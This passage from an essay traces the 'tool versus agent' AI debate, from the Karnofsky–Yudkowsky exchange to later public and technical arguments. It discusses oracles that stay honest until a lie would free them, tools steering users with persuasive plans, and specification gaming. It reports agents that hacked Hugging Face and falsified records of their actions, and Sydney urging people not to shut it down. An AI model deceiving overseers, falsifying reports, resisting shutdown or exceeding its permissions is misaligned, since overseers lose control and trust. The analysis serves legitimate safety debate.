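This distinction changes what people can learn by checking. Suppose a route planner makes a mistake on one route in a hundred. Someone who checks a few hundred routes will find out roughly how often it errs and can decide how far to trust the rest. A hostile oracle might answer honestly until a lie could free it, so hundreds of correct answers would be poor evidence about the next one.

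Karnofsky was also right that the Institute's supporters had tended to assume agency instead of arguing for it. In a paper they often recommended, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro defined an artificial intelligence as a system with goals that it tries to accomplish by acting in the world. That definition excludes tool AI without argument. But Karnofsky described what a program would be like if someone wrote it in his two separate steps, and gave much less reason to think that the most capable systems would have that structure.

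### One request through both procedures

Suppose a hospital manager asks a system for the best way to shorten the average wait in the emergency department, which is 90 minutes. The system counts a patient's wait from when a clerk registers them. It finds that the average would fall to 5 minutes if clerks registered nobody until a doctor was free. Its next best plan, hiring two more doctors for the evenings, would cut the average to 55 minutes.

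An agent sends the clerks their new instructions, and patients wait as long as before but don't appear in the figures. A tool instead shows both plans to the manager, who sees that the top one improves the figures without shortening the waits, tells the system to count from the patient's arrival, and runs it again. The calculation was equally bad in both cases, but showing the plans first gave a person the chance to catch the mistake.

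Now suppose that the manager gives the corrected request to a far more capable system. Its best plan is a new scheduling program for the entire hospital, 200,000 lines long, with a predicted average wait of 20 minutes. An agent would install the program, while a tool would display a summary of how it reorders tests, beds and shifts. The wait falls partly because the program delays care for ward patients who are getting worse slowly, a harm that nobody told the system to count. The summary is accurate but leaves this out, and no engineer could find it in the code in a reasonable time. The manager approves the plan, and the hospital ends up with the same program that the agent would have installed.

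The tool still has some advantages in the hard case. The manager can try the program on one ward, compare the results and remove it, which helps if the harm appears quickly and can be reversed. She could also refuse any plan that her staff don't understand, but the hospital would then gain little from a system that plans better than they do.

### Plans too complex to check

Much of Yudkowsky's June 2012 reply to Karnofsky concerned how a tool AI would report its plan. A chess computer can recommend moving a pawn, but a full explanation may be a tree of billions of possible continuations. A system might also propose a DNA sequence for a protein that it predicts will cure cancer, and people reading the proposal might be unable to confirm the prediction. Telling the system to make its plans understandable does not solve this, because someone then has to define "understandable" precisely enough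 to serve as a program's goal.

In *Tools versus agents* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the Oxford institute that Bostrom directed, imagined asking a superintelligent system to prevent human suffering. In the simple version, the system finds two plans, killing everyone or curing all diseases, and the user picks the cure. Armstrong expected a real list to contain thousands of ways of killing or lobotomising people, and possibly no good plan. He thought even that list would be valuable, because users could correct the system and try again.

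But a real plan would consist of instructions to fund a certain laboratory, email a certain politician or type a series of commands, with no "kill everyone" label. People would depend on the system's summary to know what the instructions would do together. Armstrong concluded that writing good summaries was nearly the whole problem. If programmers rewarded summaries that people would later agree with, the best-scoring plan might be one that altered people so that they agreed.

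Armstrong then argued that a tool looking for plans that succeed would favour plans that nobody wants to stop until it is too late. A plan that begins by killing Abdul, then Beatrice, then Claude would not work, because people would stop after the first deaths. His argument holds if the tool scores each plan by what would happen when real people tried to follow it, since they would be more likely to finish a persuasive plan, but not if the tool assumes that every plan will be completed. Karnofsky's program could be read either way, though a user who wants practical advice would usually want the tool to predict what real people would do.

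The objection about checking is strong, but it does not apply to every request. A person can confirm the factors of a large number by multiplying them, however the computer found them, and can test a new material in a laboratory. The objection applies most to plans whose results appear slowly, are spread out or cannot be undone, which were the plans that worried both sides.

### Dangers in the search itself

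Karnofsky's program was supposed to examine every possible action. If a plan has only 20 steps, with 10 options at each, there are 100 billion billion possible plans, and a computer that scored a billion every second would need more than 3,000 years to score them all. A usable system can examine only some plans, so its search method partly determines which ones a person sees.

Yudkowsky illustrated this with the Rubik's Cube. The result of any sequence of turns is easy to predict, but by his account researchers took about thirty years to find a way to solve every position in 20 moves or fewer. They succeeded by studying the puzzle's structure and writing new programs. He argued that a system that planned better than people would have to do similar work in the step Karnofsky had simply called prediction. Tallinn had complained in 2011 that this step was a rug with all the potential problems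 swept under it.

Karnofsky addressed the fear that a tool would seize resources in order to think. He pointed out that people consider actions all the time without performing them, and that a program with fixed data and no instruction to acquire anything need not reach outside its computer. His answer is convincing if people have written and understood the whole program.

He also gave Tallinn a reason to expect that designers would understand the prediction step. They could build a superhuman chess player by trial and error, he argued, because they know the rules and can simulate the game exactly. They could not simulate the whole world, so they would have to understand what intelligence consists of before they could build a general intelligence. Samuel had made almost the same assumption in the 1960s. Large language models later gained broad abilities from human writing, without a simulated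 world or a worked-out theory of intelligence. This removes his reason for expecting that someone will have read and understood the prediction step, though it does not show that the models' internal calculations are dangerous.

### Automating the last step

A short program could turn a tool that displays a plan into an agent that executes it, as Karnofsky had more or less agreed. So whether it remains a tool depends largely on its owners. Karnofsky thought they would be cautious, because it is conventional wisdom that nobody should let a computer act until they are very sure it will help. He cited software in general as evidence that people prefer to receive suggestions.

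Yudkowsky thought Karnofsky had looked only at the software that people notice. A computer moves data around in memory without its owner's approval, and a car adjusts the fuel mixture without the driver's. Factory robots do the work themselves, and trading programs buy and sell faster than anyone could approve the orders. A system administrator on Less Wrong said he usually wrote a program that answered a question, waited until it did so reliably, and then let it act with as little human input as possible. He added that the results sometimes surprised him even after long experience.

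Readers in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012), a Less Wrong discussion of this part of the critique, listed autopilots, guided missiles and security systems as further cases where speed or capability had led people to hand over control. These examples show that people often automate the last step, especially when advice would arrive too late to be useful. They are weaker evidence about rare, expensive and slow decisions, where a day's delay does little harm. Gwern Branwen later expanded the point into a broader economic argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*.

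Karnofsky considered the worst case, in which a group releases an agent to win a race for power. He argued that such people would already be ignoring common sense about safety, so they would hardly slow down to apply the Institute's theory. He favoured security measures to stop anyone from launching an unsafe agent. His argument is a fair criticism of the Institute's programme, but under his solution the safety of tools would depend on somebody preventing other people from building agents.

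### Where a tool ends

A self-driving car fits badly into the two procedures. A passenger names a destination and the car does the rest, which makes it an agent by Karnofsky's definition. It would not be useful as a tool, because a passenger who took two seconds to approve each turn of the wheel would approve it too late. At 100 kilometres an hour, the car covers about 56 metres in that time.

One Less Wrong commenter nevertheless thought such cars posed little threat, because they can do only a few kinds of thing, they operate among other drivers, and customers will stop buying models that drive badly. He proposed worrying instead about systems that could take a very broad range of actions without checks from people or other systems. By this standard, whether a system acts on its own does not determine how dangerous it is, since a harmless thermostat does so and Karnofsky's imagined adviser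 on superweapons does not.

Karnofsky's own proposal also crossed the line between tool and agent in places. He allowed a tool to collect data through a small set of approved actions, such as Google queries, and expected people to drop particular stages of human review once the tool had proved reliable at them. He saw this as careful experimentation, one domain at a time. But a tool can gradually become an agent this way, and his definition gives no point at which the owners should stop. He could reply that a blurred line is still useful when the most worrying systems, such as a general planner with access to everything, are far from it.

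### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

In 2011, Tallinn told Karnofsky about a classification of AI systems from a book Bostrom was writing. Oracles answer questions, genies fulfil wishes, and sovereigns have an open-ended mandate to operate in the world. The book, *Superintelligence*, came out in 2014 and added a fourth category, tools, which are systems not designed to pursue goals.

Bostrom no longer presented the oracle as simply the cautious choice. He still saw advantages in it, noting that even an untrustworthy oracle could help with questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. But he thought its owners might use its answers to gain enormous power, and that the types of AI he compared were less distinct than their names suggested. For instance, a genie that previewed its actions and waited for permission would be much like a tool with a button for carrying out its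 plan.

Bostrom doubted that tools would stay harmless as they became more capable. When programmers specify only what counts as success and leave a powerful search to find the means, the result may meet the specification in a way nobody intended. He described an experiment in which an evolutionary search had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The winning circuit worked as a crude radio that picked up signals from nearby computers instead of generating its own. A sufficiently advanced search might also have to manage its own work, such as by planning how to get more computing power, and it would then resemble an agent. Bostrom suggested that it might be better to build an agent deliberately, with explicit goals that people could examine, than to let one emerge by accident.

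The radio circuit shows that a search with no will of its own can use methods its designers never considered. The circuit did no harm, however, and the researchers worked out what it was doing. Bostrom's further prediction, that a search could acquire resources, was about systems that did not exist. His preference for explicit goals also assumed that designers could write those goals down and build them in. Karnofsky had similarly assumed that designers could separate the calculation from the action.

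Armstrong had reached a different conclusion from either man. He thought a tool was only slightly safer than a free agent, and that an oracle was a more sensible compromise.

### Later concessions

Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's director, read Karnofsky's critique before it appeared. He replied that its complaints were either correct or mistaken in ways the Institute had never clearly explained in writing, and he put tool AI in the second group. Yudkowsky defended the omission by saying that many experts had each proposed a different "obvious" solution, and that tool AI was rarely among them. He also argued that judging whether a tool was safe would require the same specialists as designing a safe agent. In later comments, he said he did not mean to deny every difference in safety between tools and agents.

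Karnofsky and Yudkowsky did not settle how well people could understand the workings of a tool AI. Karnofsky pointed out that software developers regularly build displays that make complicated calculations intelligible. Yudkowsky cited the winning entry in a Netflix competition to predict film ratings, which he described as a blend of 107 algorithms, and thought anyone would struggle to explain why it made a given prediction. Karnofsky guessed that its developers had good ways of finding out.

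By 2016 Karnofsky was leading Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that had grown out of GiveWell, and had become an advocate of work on AI risk. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that he had once assumed experts had strong reasons for their lack of concern, and had thought the difference between tools and agents was likely one of them. After he got to know AI researchers, he concluded that no established field had real expertise in AI risk.

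In his longer account, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he says he saw no AI researchers use his argument, even in response to *Superintelligence*. This lowered his confidence that the distinction mattered at all. The researchers' failure to use the argument was a sensible reason to give up his theory about what they were thinking, but weak evidence that the argument was wrong, since by his own account most of them had not considered the subject closely.

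Karnofsky's technical reasons bear more directly on tool AI. He thought that with reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful behaviour, an effective agent might be much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. Both reinforcement learning and deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks, also seemed to make it extremely hard to see how a system reached its conclusions. In 2012 he had recognised both possibilities but thought them unlikely. He wrote that the tool approach still had some potential, although he now saw a greater risk that it would prove infeasible.

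Karnofsky later joined Anthropic. According to Clearer Thinking, he works there on the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of more capable models. In a 2025 interview summarised by Wiblin, he said that humanity was handling the arrival of AGI about as badly as possible, but gave roughly even odds that things would go well even if people remained reckless.

*Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* (2023) revisited the dispute after chatbots had become widespread, and its contributors disagreed about who had won. One thought developers were clearly heading towards agents and would stop only if they coordinated. Another thought both sides had been fairly wrong, because single systems had become useful for far more tasks than the defenders of tool AI expected while remaining "extremely non-agentic". As evidence, a contributor recalled that testers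 had to coax GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, into steps that a system with even rudimentary agency should have taken unprompted. Another recalled that Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot, had tried to persuade people not to shut it down.

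## What companies, officials and critics have said in public since late 2014

Karnofsky and his critics argued about one way to design AI, on websites that few outsiders read. In late 2014, scientists, investors and company heads began using the word "tool" in a more public argument, through essays, speeches and Senate testimony. They usually applied it to all AI. Some wanted to reassure people, and at least one was asking for regulation when they used it.

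### Machines without intentions

After Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and others warned of dangerous AI, the roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote an essay telling everyone to relax. Brooks had co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and by 2014 he chaired another robot company, Rethink Robotics, for whose website he wrote the essay. *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014) is Robohub's reprint of it. Brooks argued that the worriers had mistaken progress in one part of intelligence for progress in all of it. Deep learning could teach a machine to recognise a cat, or to predict from temperature readings that something in a jet engine was about to fail, but it did not give the machine an intention or a goal. He thought a malevolent AI would need both an intention and a deep understanding of people, and that these would most likely take centuries.

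His best example was the Roomba, which he thought perhaps had more volition than any other robot. It finds its way around furniture and circles a dirty patch until it no longer detects the sound of dirt in its suction system. But it cannot tell a person from any other obstacle and does not know that houses exist.

This forecast is a version of the no-goals claim, and it concerns malice. Wiener's bottle factory ruins its owner without malice or any representation of having an owner. A machine that can't distinguish people from furniture is harmless if it is small and slow, like a Roomba, but a truck with the same limitation would be alarming.

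Brooks also cited a review of 95 predictions of human-level AI, which found that experts' predictions looked no different from other people's and tended to put its arrival 15 to 25 years away. He concluded that nobody knows when it will arrive, which is as good a reason to doubt his own timetable of "centuries" as to doubt the shorter one.

Motherboard admired the essay but pointed out that Brooks's company was developing Baxter, a robot "whose only function is putting people out of work". In *Remarks on AI* (2017), Daniela Rus, who headed the AI laboratory at MIT, called AI "just a tool", incredibly powerful but not inherently good or bad. This is the neutrality thesis, and it leaves open whether people can control something so powerful.

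The investor Marc Andreessen went further than either of them in June 2023. *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023) described AI as a computer program like any other, "owned by people and controlled by people". He called the idea that it might decide to kill humanity a category error. He wrote that AI has no goals because it is not alive, and that it will not come alive "any more than your toaster will". He presented the alarm about AI as one more panic about technology, and linked to Pessimists Archive's article on Wiener to show that it was not the first about AI.

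The toaster comparison has a serious argument behind it. Animals fight to survive because evolution shaped them to, and computer programs have no such history, which is a fair reason not to expect a survival instinct in a machine. But goals can come from sources other than evolution. Engineers gave the torpedo its target, and developers train models by rewarding success at tasks.

The writer Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy of the essay, accused Andreessen of a bait and switch. One passage describes AI as ordinary software, and another describes it as a tutor for every child, "infinitely patient, infinitely compassionate", that offers "the machine version of infinite love". Andreessen could answer that he was describing how the tutor would behave, since a program can be patient without feeling anything. That answer is reasonable, but he judges AI's benefits by its behaviour and its dangers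 by whether it is alive, even though a program could also behave like an enemy without feeling anything.

### "Tool" in the Senate

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. Senator Richard Blumenthal read out Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and asked him what his biggest nightmare was.

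On jobs, Altman said that it was important to think of GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, as "a tool, not a creature", that people had a great deal of control over it, and that it was good at "tasks, not jobs". Another witness, the psychologist Gary Marcus, then said that he did not think Altman's worst fear was unemployment and that Altman had never said what it was. Altman replied that he feared the industry would do significant harm to the world, and said, "I think if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong."

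Altman therefore made the control claim about one existing model and warned about the technology in general. He also suggested that the government might require licences and tests for models above a certain capability threshold, which goes against the use-regulation claim.

Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, told the same senators that "AI is just a tool" and drew a different conclusion. She said that because tools can serve different purposes, Congress should regulate particular uses of AI and not the technology itself, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. She also wanted companies to tell consumers when they were dealing with an AI system. She said the systems were "within our control today". Marcus disagreed, comparing them to bulls in a china shop and saying even their makers did not entirely understand how they worked.

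People who agreed that AI is a tool still disagreed about how to regulate it. Montgomery's conclusion also depends on the assumption that the danger lies mostly in what people choose to do with a model. Altman's proposal makes sense if a sufficiently capable model is dangerous before anyone has chosen a use for it.

Altman used the same phrase with legislators in private. Representative Ro Khanna told CNN (2023) that at a dinner for members of both parties, Altman had stressed that AI was a tool and not a "creature". Khanna thought Altman's most helpful contribution was "ramping down the hype". So the phrase reassured at least one legislator, although most of those there still accepted that regulation would be necessary.

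After the hearing, Altman told reporters that it is important to keep calling AI a tool "because it's so tempting to anthropomorphize it" (Fox News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman speaks after congressional hearing on AI*). This is advice about how to think about AI, and someone can follow it and still believe that the tool may go badly wrong.

Others used the word "tool" to oppose new rules. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, calls AI "a tool that will make other tools more productive" in the institute's *A Real Risk for Artificial Intelligence*. He compares fears of AI to the seventeenth-century fear of witches, and objects to rules that address predicted harm instead of actual harm. He writes that most of the fears rest on an unspoken assumption that societies will build tools and lose control of them. Past false alarms are a reason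 for some scepticism, but they cannot show that people will keep control of a particular system. Lewis mentions that militaries automated air defence because people react too slowly to incoming missiles, the kind of case that worried Wiener.

By 2026 some senators were more interested in who should pay. That July, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and on 30 September a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue AI". The chairman, Josh Hawley, suggested a rule for developers: "if you break it, you pay for it" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). This is a version of the responsibility claim, and Andrew Ferguson had used the word "tool" to support a similar conclusion earlier in September. Hawley also said that Altman had declined an invitation to testify, so the hearing has no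 record of whether Altman would still have called OpenAI's systems tools.

### From tools to workers

Jensen Huang rejected the word "tool" at an Nvidia conference in Washington on 28 October 2025. "AI is not a tool. AI is work," he said, according to Nvidia, whose account describes a shift "from tools to AI workers". In a transcript of the speech, *NVIDIA at GTC October*, he argues that Excel, Word and web browsers are tools because people use them, whereas AI can use tools itself. In his examples, an AI system that books a holiday uses a web browser, and a robotaxi contains an invisible chauffeur whose tool is the car.

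By this test, however, AI is also a tool. Huang mentioned in the same speech that every software engineer at Nvidia uses Cursor, an AI system for writing code. Cursor in turn uses other software. A thing can both use tools and be one, like a robot arm holding a welding torch.

Huang's argument was also about money. He put the market for computing tools at about $1 trillion and the world economy at about $100 trillion. AI that customers buy as a tool competes for a share of the tools market. If they buy it as labour, it can compete for a share of the whole economy, and 1 percent of that would equal the entire tools market. Nvidia's customers would need many chips to supply that much work.

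Huang's description assumes that AI will act, though not necessarily that it has aims of its own, so it is hard to reconcile with a future of systems that only advise. He later gave a keynote in Taipei on what Kerravala (2026), in *Five thoughts from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s GTC Taipei 2026 keynote*, calls the "age of agents", meaning systems that observe, reason, plan and act. He still made the control claim in September 2026, when he compared AI to the car.

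### Suleyman's two positions

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and now runs Microsoft AI, has argued both that AI is more than a tool and that it must never become more than an instrument. In a TED talk posted in April 2024, Suleyman (2024) admitted that he and others in the field had tended to call AI "just tools". He now thought this description missed what was happening, because AIs were more dynamic and unpredictable than "mere tools, which are entirely subject to human control", and he proposed thinking of them as a new digital species.

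Suleyman told the audience not to take the comparison literally, and its limits became clear when his host asked about machines that copied themselves in nanoseconds. He replied that this ability was very unlikely to emerge by accident and that engineers would have to build it in. He was assuming that designers could control what their systems were able to do, minutes after saying that such systems were not entirely subject to control. Both statements can be true if designers can rule out specific abilities without being able to predict everything else, but he did not explain why self-copying would be one of the abilities they can rule out.

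By August 2025 Suleyman was more worried about AI that seemed to be a person. Willison (2025) quotes an essay in which he urged companies to build AI for people and "not to be a digital person". He took a harder position on 16 September 2026 in *A warning about 'model welfare'* (Suleyman, 2026), describing AIs as "internally hollow" systems that accomplish goals set by humans and have no "innate preferences or underlying motivations". He attacked Anthropic for training its model Claude to treat its own moral status as an open question, and warned that this would create a "synthetic species" that people might be unable to control.

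In his essay, Suleyman makes the no-goals claim but rejects the control claim. He calls controlling something more capable than all of humanity an immense challenge, and uses the Hugging Face break-in as an example. By his account, about 1,200 agents had the simple objective of scoring as well as possible on a test. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages, coordinated an attack and falsified records of what they had done. None of this requires underlying motivations in Suleyman's sense, since people supplied the objective, but it suggests that systems that follow instructions can still be dangerous.

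His claim that AIs have no goals is also partly a recommendation. He writes that AIs are hollow and "must remain" that way, and he fears that training could make them act as though they had rights and desires. If acting this way would be enough to make them uncontrollable, a lack of inner feelings offers little protection. He has since said that he would consider rights for AI if he saw evidence of consciousness (Landymore, 2026, *Microsoft AI CEO Says He's Open to Agents Deserving Rights*).

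Suleyman meanwhile described AI as a substitute for staff. According to UTS (2026), a post from the University of Technology Sydney, he told the *Financial Times* in February 2026 that AI would absorb white-collar jobs, including those of lawyers and accountants, within 12 to 18 months. In June, in the Decoder interview *Microsoft’s AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won’t take your job*, he said his AI assistant's daily briefing was better than what his chief of staff could produce.

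### Competitor, collaborator or tool

In these sales pitches, Huang and Suleyman describe systems that act by themselves, as Yuval Noah Harari does in his disagreement with Anoush Margaryan. Harari meant this as a warning, but Huang presents it mainly as a reason to buy.

Margaryan objects to both the warning and the pitch. She distinguishes three ways of describing AI, as a competitor, a collaborator or a tool, and puts Harari's statement in the first. She links the competitor view to transhumanism, a movement that hopes to improve on human beings through technology, and says it treats people as imperfect machines. Talk of "human-AI collaboration" is friendlier but, in her view, just as mistaken, because collaborators must have a comparable capacity for intentional action and moral responsibility, and AI systems lack it. Calling them partners therefore makes people and artefacts seem more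 alike than they are.

This is a good objection to calling software a colleague. It is weaker against Harari, because his warning doesn't depend on machines being people's moral equals. Grouping the warning with transhumanism doesn't show that it is wrong. Margaryan also gives an example that supports Harari. In 1960 the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider imagined people setting the goals while computers did the routine work under their control. She notes that even he admitted people might stay involved more to serve the machines than to be served by them. People would then have lost much of their control to something that met none of her conditions for agency.

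### Does the word change with the audience?

Critics often accuse AI companies of calling their products "tools" when talking to legislators, who might regulate them, and "workers" or "agents" when talking to customers, who might pay more for those than for a tool. The table groups the main statements by audience.

| Speaker | Date | Audience | Position on the six claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brooks, Rethink Robotics | November 2014 | Readers of his company's website | Makes the no-goals claim |
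| Altman, OpenAI | May 2023 | Senators | Makes the control claim for GPT-4; proposes licensing models, against the use-regulation claim |
| Montgomery, IBM | May 2023 | Senators | Makes the control and use-regulation claims |
| Marcus, critic | May 2023 | Senators | Disputes the control claim |
| Andreessen, investor | June 2023 | General readers | Makes the no-goals and control claims |
| Suleyman, Microsoft | April 2024 | TED audience | Disputes the control claim |
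| Harari, critic | By August 2025 | Television viewers | Disputes the control claim |
| Margaryan, critic | August 2025 | Readers of a university website | Makes the no-goals claim; recommends human control |
| Huang, Nvidia | October 2025 | Customers, developers and officials | None directly; assumes that AI will act, not only advise |
| Suleyman, Microsoft | September 2026 | Readers of his website | Makes the no-goals claim; disputes the control claim |
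| Hawley, senator | September 2026 | Senate hearing | Makes a version of the responsibility claim |

Altman and Montgomery both said "tool" to senators, which fits the first half of the accusation. The second half requires that OpenAI or IBM marketed the same systems as workers at about the same time, and neither statement shows that. Altman's written evidence, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), refers to "AI tools such as ChatGPT", but software companies call almost everything they sell a tool.

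Huang is the clearest example of a company head selling AI as labour, and he did it at a Washington conference that Quartz described as a policy statement as well as a product showcase. Nvidia used this language openly with officials. In its invitation to its next Washington conference, in late 2026, the company addressed developers and policymakers together and promised them "super intelligence".

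Altman also does not neatly fit the accusation that companies play down AI's danger to legislators. He told senators that AI was an unusual technology that could do great harm, and proposed restrictions on the most capable models, including his own company's. A critic might say that licences would also keep out smaller competitors, and Andreessen made that kind of charge against AI company heads in general. But that charge accuses companies of exaggerating the danger.

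Suleyman comes closest to using both descriptions at once. He described AI as a chief of staff in June 2026 and as a hollow engine in September. But he was speaking to the public both times, and both descriptions can be true, because the first is about how much useful work a system does and the second is about whether it has an inner life.

In May 2023 the best-known AI products mostly answered questions, while by October 2025 Huang could point to products that made bookings and wrote software. A speaker who said "tool" in 2023 and "worker" in 2025 may have changed the word because the product had changed. A fair test would compare what one company told each audience about one product within the same few months, and would include ordinary statements as well as the memorable ones that journalists quote.

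Sebastiaan Crul, a philosopher and economist, wrote a series of essays on metaphors for AI. In one of them, *The enduring tool metaphor in AI discourse* (2023), he argues that companies, governments and consultants keep treating AI as a tool even though most people would agree that it hardly resembles one. Managers ask which tasks they should use it for, and officials ask which uses to encourage or forbid. Crul offers these as typical questions but does not count how often people ask them. If he is right, customers also think of AI as a tool, and the word is too common to be much evidence that a company is trying to avoid regulation.

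Speeches alone, even a complete record of them, can't establish why someone called AI a "tool". Altman said he wanted to stop senators from imagining a creature, but he may instead have wanted to soothe them, or simply thought the word described GPT-4 fairly. He would have said the same thing in each case. Drafts, internal emails or testimony from colleagues could help to separate these explanations, as a sales manual would have for the story about IBM's salesmen. Speeches can't establish the motive in Andreessen's charge that professional AI safety experts are "paid to be doomers" either, and anyone who accepts that charge as an argument would also have to discount the opinions of people who invest in AI.

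## Arguments about whether a useful AI can remain a tool

In 2012 Karnofsky's critics pointed out that people often let software carry out its own recommendations, though that habit can change. Later writers tried to work out how strong the pressure to build agents is, and whether people could stay in control of the agents they built.

### The cost of waiting for a person

In an essay first published in 2016, Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on technology, gave two reasons why agents would outcompete systems that only advise. Agents are worth more to their owners because they can act without waiting for a person. They also become more intelligent, because learning to choose actions improves learning in general.

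An example illustrates the first reason. Suppose an AI system at an insurance company proposes 600 actions an hour, such as paying a claim or writing to a customer, and a person needs one minute to review each. Ten reviewers working without a break could keep up. A faster version that proposes 6,000 actions an hour would need 100 reviewers. If the company keeps the original ten, they have six seconds for each action, which is too short for their approval to mean much.

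As AI systems get faster, human review also takes up a larger share of the total time. If a system takes nine minutes to prepare a decision and a person takes one minute to check it, removing the person saves a tenth of the time. If the system needs only six seconds, removing the person makes the whole process eleven times faster. This follows from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that the steps that stay slow limit how much a process gains from speeding up another step.

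Gwern also expects people to become worse at checking an AI's work. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked among the program's suggestions. By his account, from around 2007 human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

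The economic argument is weaker for slow, rare decisions, and companies can review frequent ones selectively. If the insurer's staff check only the riskiest 60 of every 600 actions, one reviewer is enough, provided the insurer has a reliable way to identify them.

Removing people can be expensive too. Knight Capital, a trading firm, lost more than $400 million in under an hour in 2012 because of faulty software. Gwern finds this unsurprising, since a firm in that business could not be profitable with many people slowing its decisions. He accepts that laws and the fear of rare disasters may delay the spread of agents, but thinks the pressure to use them will always exist. If he is right, a company or army that uses AI only for advice will need some assurance that its rivals are doing the same.

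### Whether acting improves thinking

The second argument is that a system can learn much faster when it chooses what to find out next than when it is limited to a fixed collection of data.

Suppose a laboratory wants to find, to within one degree, the temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees at which an alloy fails. If it tests temperatures at random, it will need on the order of a thousand tests. If it chooses each temperature based on the previous result, it can start at 500 and halve the remaining range each time, so ten tests are enough.

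Gwern gives the example of AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind that plays the board game Go. AlphaGo first learned to predict moves from records of human games. It then improved from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself, partly because it could explore positions that never appeared in the records. He also offers a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can always choose only to communicate, so it can match any tool, and it can do better whenever some other action would help.

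The proof assumes that the agent has learned when not to act, and it compares systems only by how well they perform. An owner may also care how much damage a system can do when it is wrong, and by that standard being able to do more is sometimes a disadvantage.

Much of this argument also relies on a very broad meaning of "action". Gwern counts a neural network as acting when it chooses which part of an image to examine or how long to keep calculating. These choices improve results, but they happen inside the computer, and a system can make all of them while still only giving advice. Even AlphaGo's self-play took place in a simulated game. When AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, a member of DeepMind's team placed its stones on the board. Formally, AlphaGo was advising that team member, though he had no part in choosing the moves.

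The argument is stronger where simulations are not good enough and the useful data come from trying things in the world. A robot arm moving at random would almost never grip an object successfully, so a record of its movements would teach a system very little about gripping. The system needs to try its best guess, see what happens and try again. Even then, a person could sometimes run the trials that the system recommends, as the laboratory staff could with the alloy.

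At first, Gwern considered it mostly theoretical that a tool might start planning like an agent. He changed his mind after seeing how well GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, could imitate an agent. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 only to predict text. But much human writing describes people pursuing goals, and a model that predicts what such a person would do next has learned something about how to pursue those goals. A developer can then write a short program that carries out the predicted steps. A model trained only to predict can therefore serve as either a tool or an agent.

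### Many services instead of one agent

The engineer K. Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that AI could become superhuman at almost everything without anyone building a general agent. He described a future of "comprehensive AI services", in which many systems each perform a bounded task. One of the services would be developing new services, so the collection could keep growing. Agents would be one kind of product among many, and progress would not depend on them.

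Drexler's example of a safe and potentially superhuman service is translation. A translation system might need extensive knowledge of the world, but its task is limited to turning one text into another. He concluded that limiting a system's task does not require limiting its knowledge.

Drexler also disagreed with the economic case for agents, arguing that competition gives people little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI. A company deciding whether to build a factory does not lose money by waiting a second, as a trading firm can. He argued that people could also guide and monitor AI research without taking part in the fast cycle of experiments or slowing it down.

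Drexler also proposed a way to address Stuart Armstrong's worry that a tool might favour persuasive plans over good ones. Designers can train an adviser to predict the results of an action, assuming the client takes it, rather than to produce good results. A hospital manager might ask the adviser how long patients would wait if she hired two more doctors. Its training would not reward it for persuading her to hire them. Drexler admitted that competition might still favour systems whose messages were appealing for the wrong reasons.

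Drexler also acknowledged that the services could help people build dangerous agents, and that the conditions for preventing agent-like behaviour from emerging needed further study. A simpler difficulty is that somebody has to pass work between the services. If a company uses fifty of them, the employee who does this will slow the work down, which gives the company a reason to automate the job. It would then own a system that uses fifty tools to pursue the company's aims, much as an agent does. Drexler argued that a system of services is not equivalent to a single agent, which may be true of its structure, but its owners could still have trouble stopping it.

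Developers have since built a few very general models and used them to run thousands of separate products. This removes some of the safety Drexler hoped for, though it doesn't refute him, since he allowed for broad knowledge inside a narrow service. A translation product that runs on a general model has abilities unrelated to translation, and only the product's design keeps people from using them.

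Drexler also expected that people could catch a dishonest AI system by comparing its answers with those of other systems, because collusion among them would be fragile and easy to disrupt. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were able to coordinate because they had found a way to communicate. Such communication is one of the conditions that designers would need to prevent.

### A causal test for agency

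People on both sides of this debate assume they can tell a tool from an agent. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposed a formal test. It defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would follow a different policy (the rule connecting what it observes to what it does) if its actions had different effects.

The definition excludes things that are useful by accident. A rock may be the right size to block a pipe, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. By contrast, a company that sets its price to maximise profit would change that price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to cost.

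The main example is a mouse standing in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the intended side with probability 0.75 and on the other side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The mouse's chances of getting it are:

- going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70
- going left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

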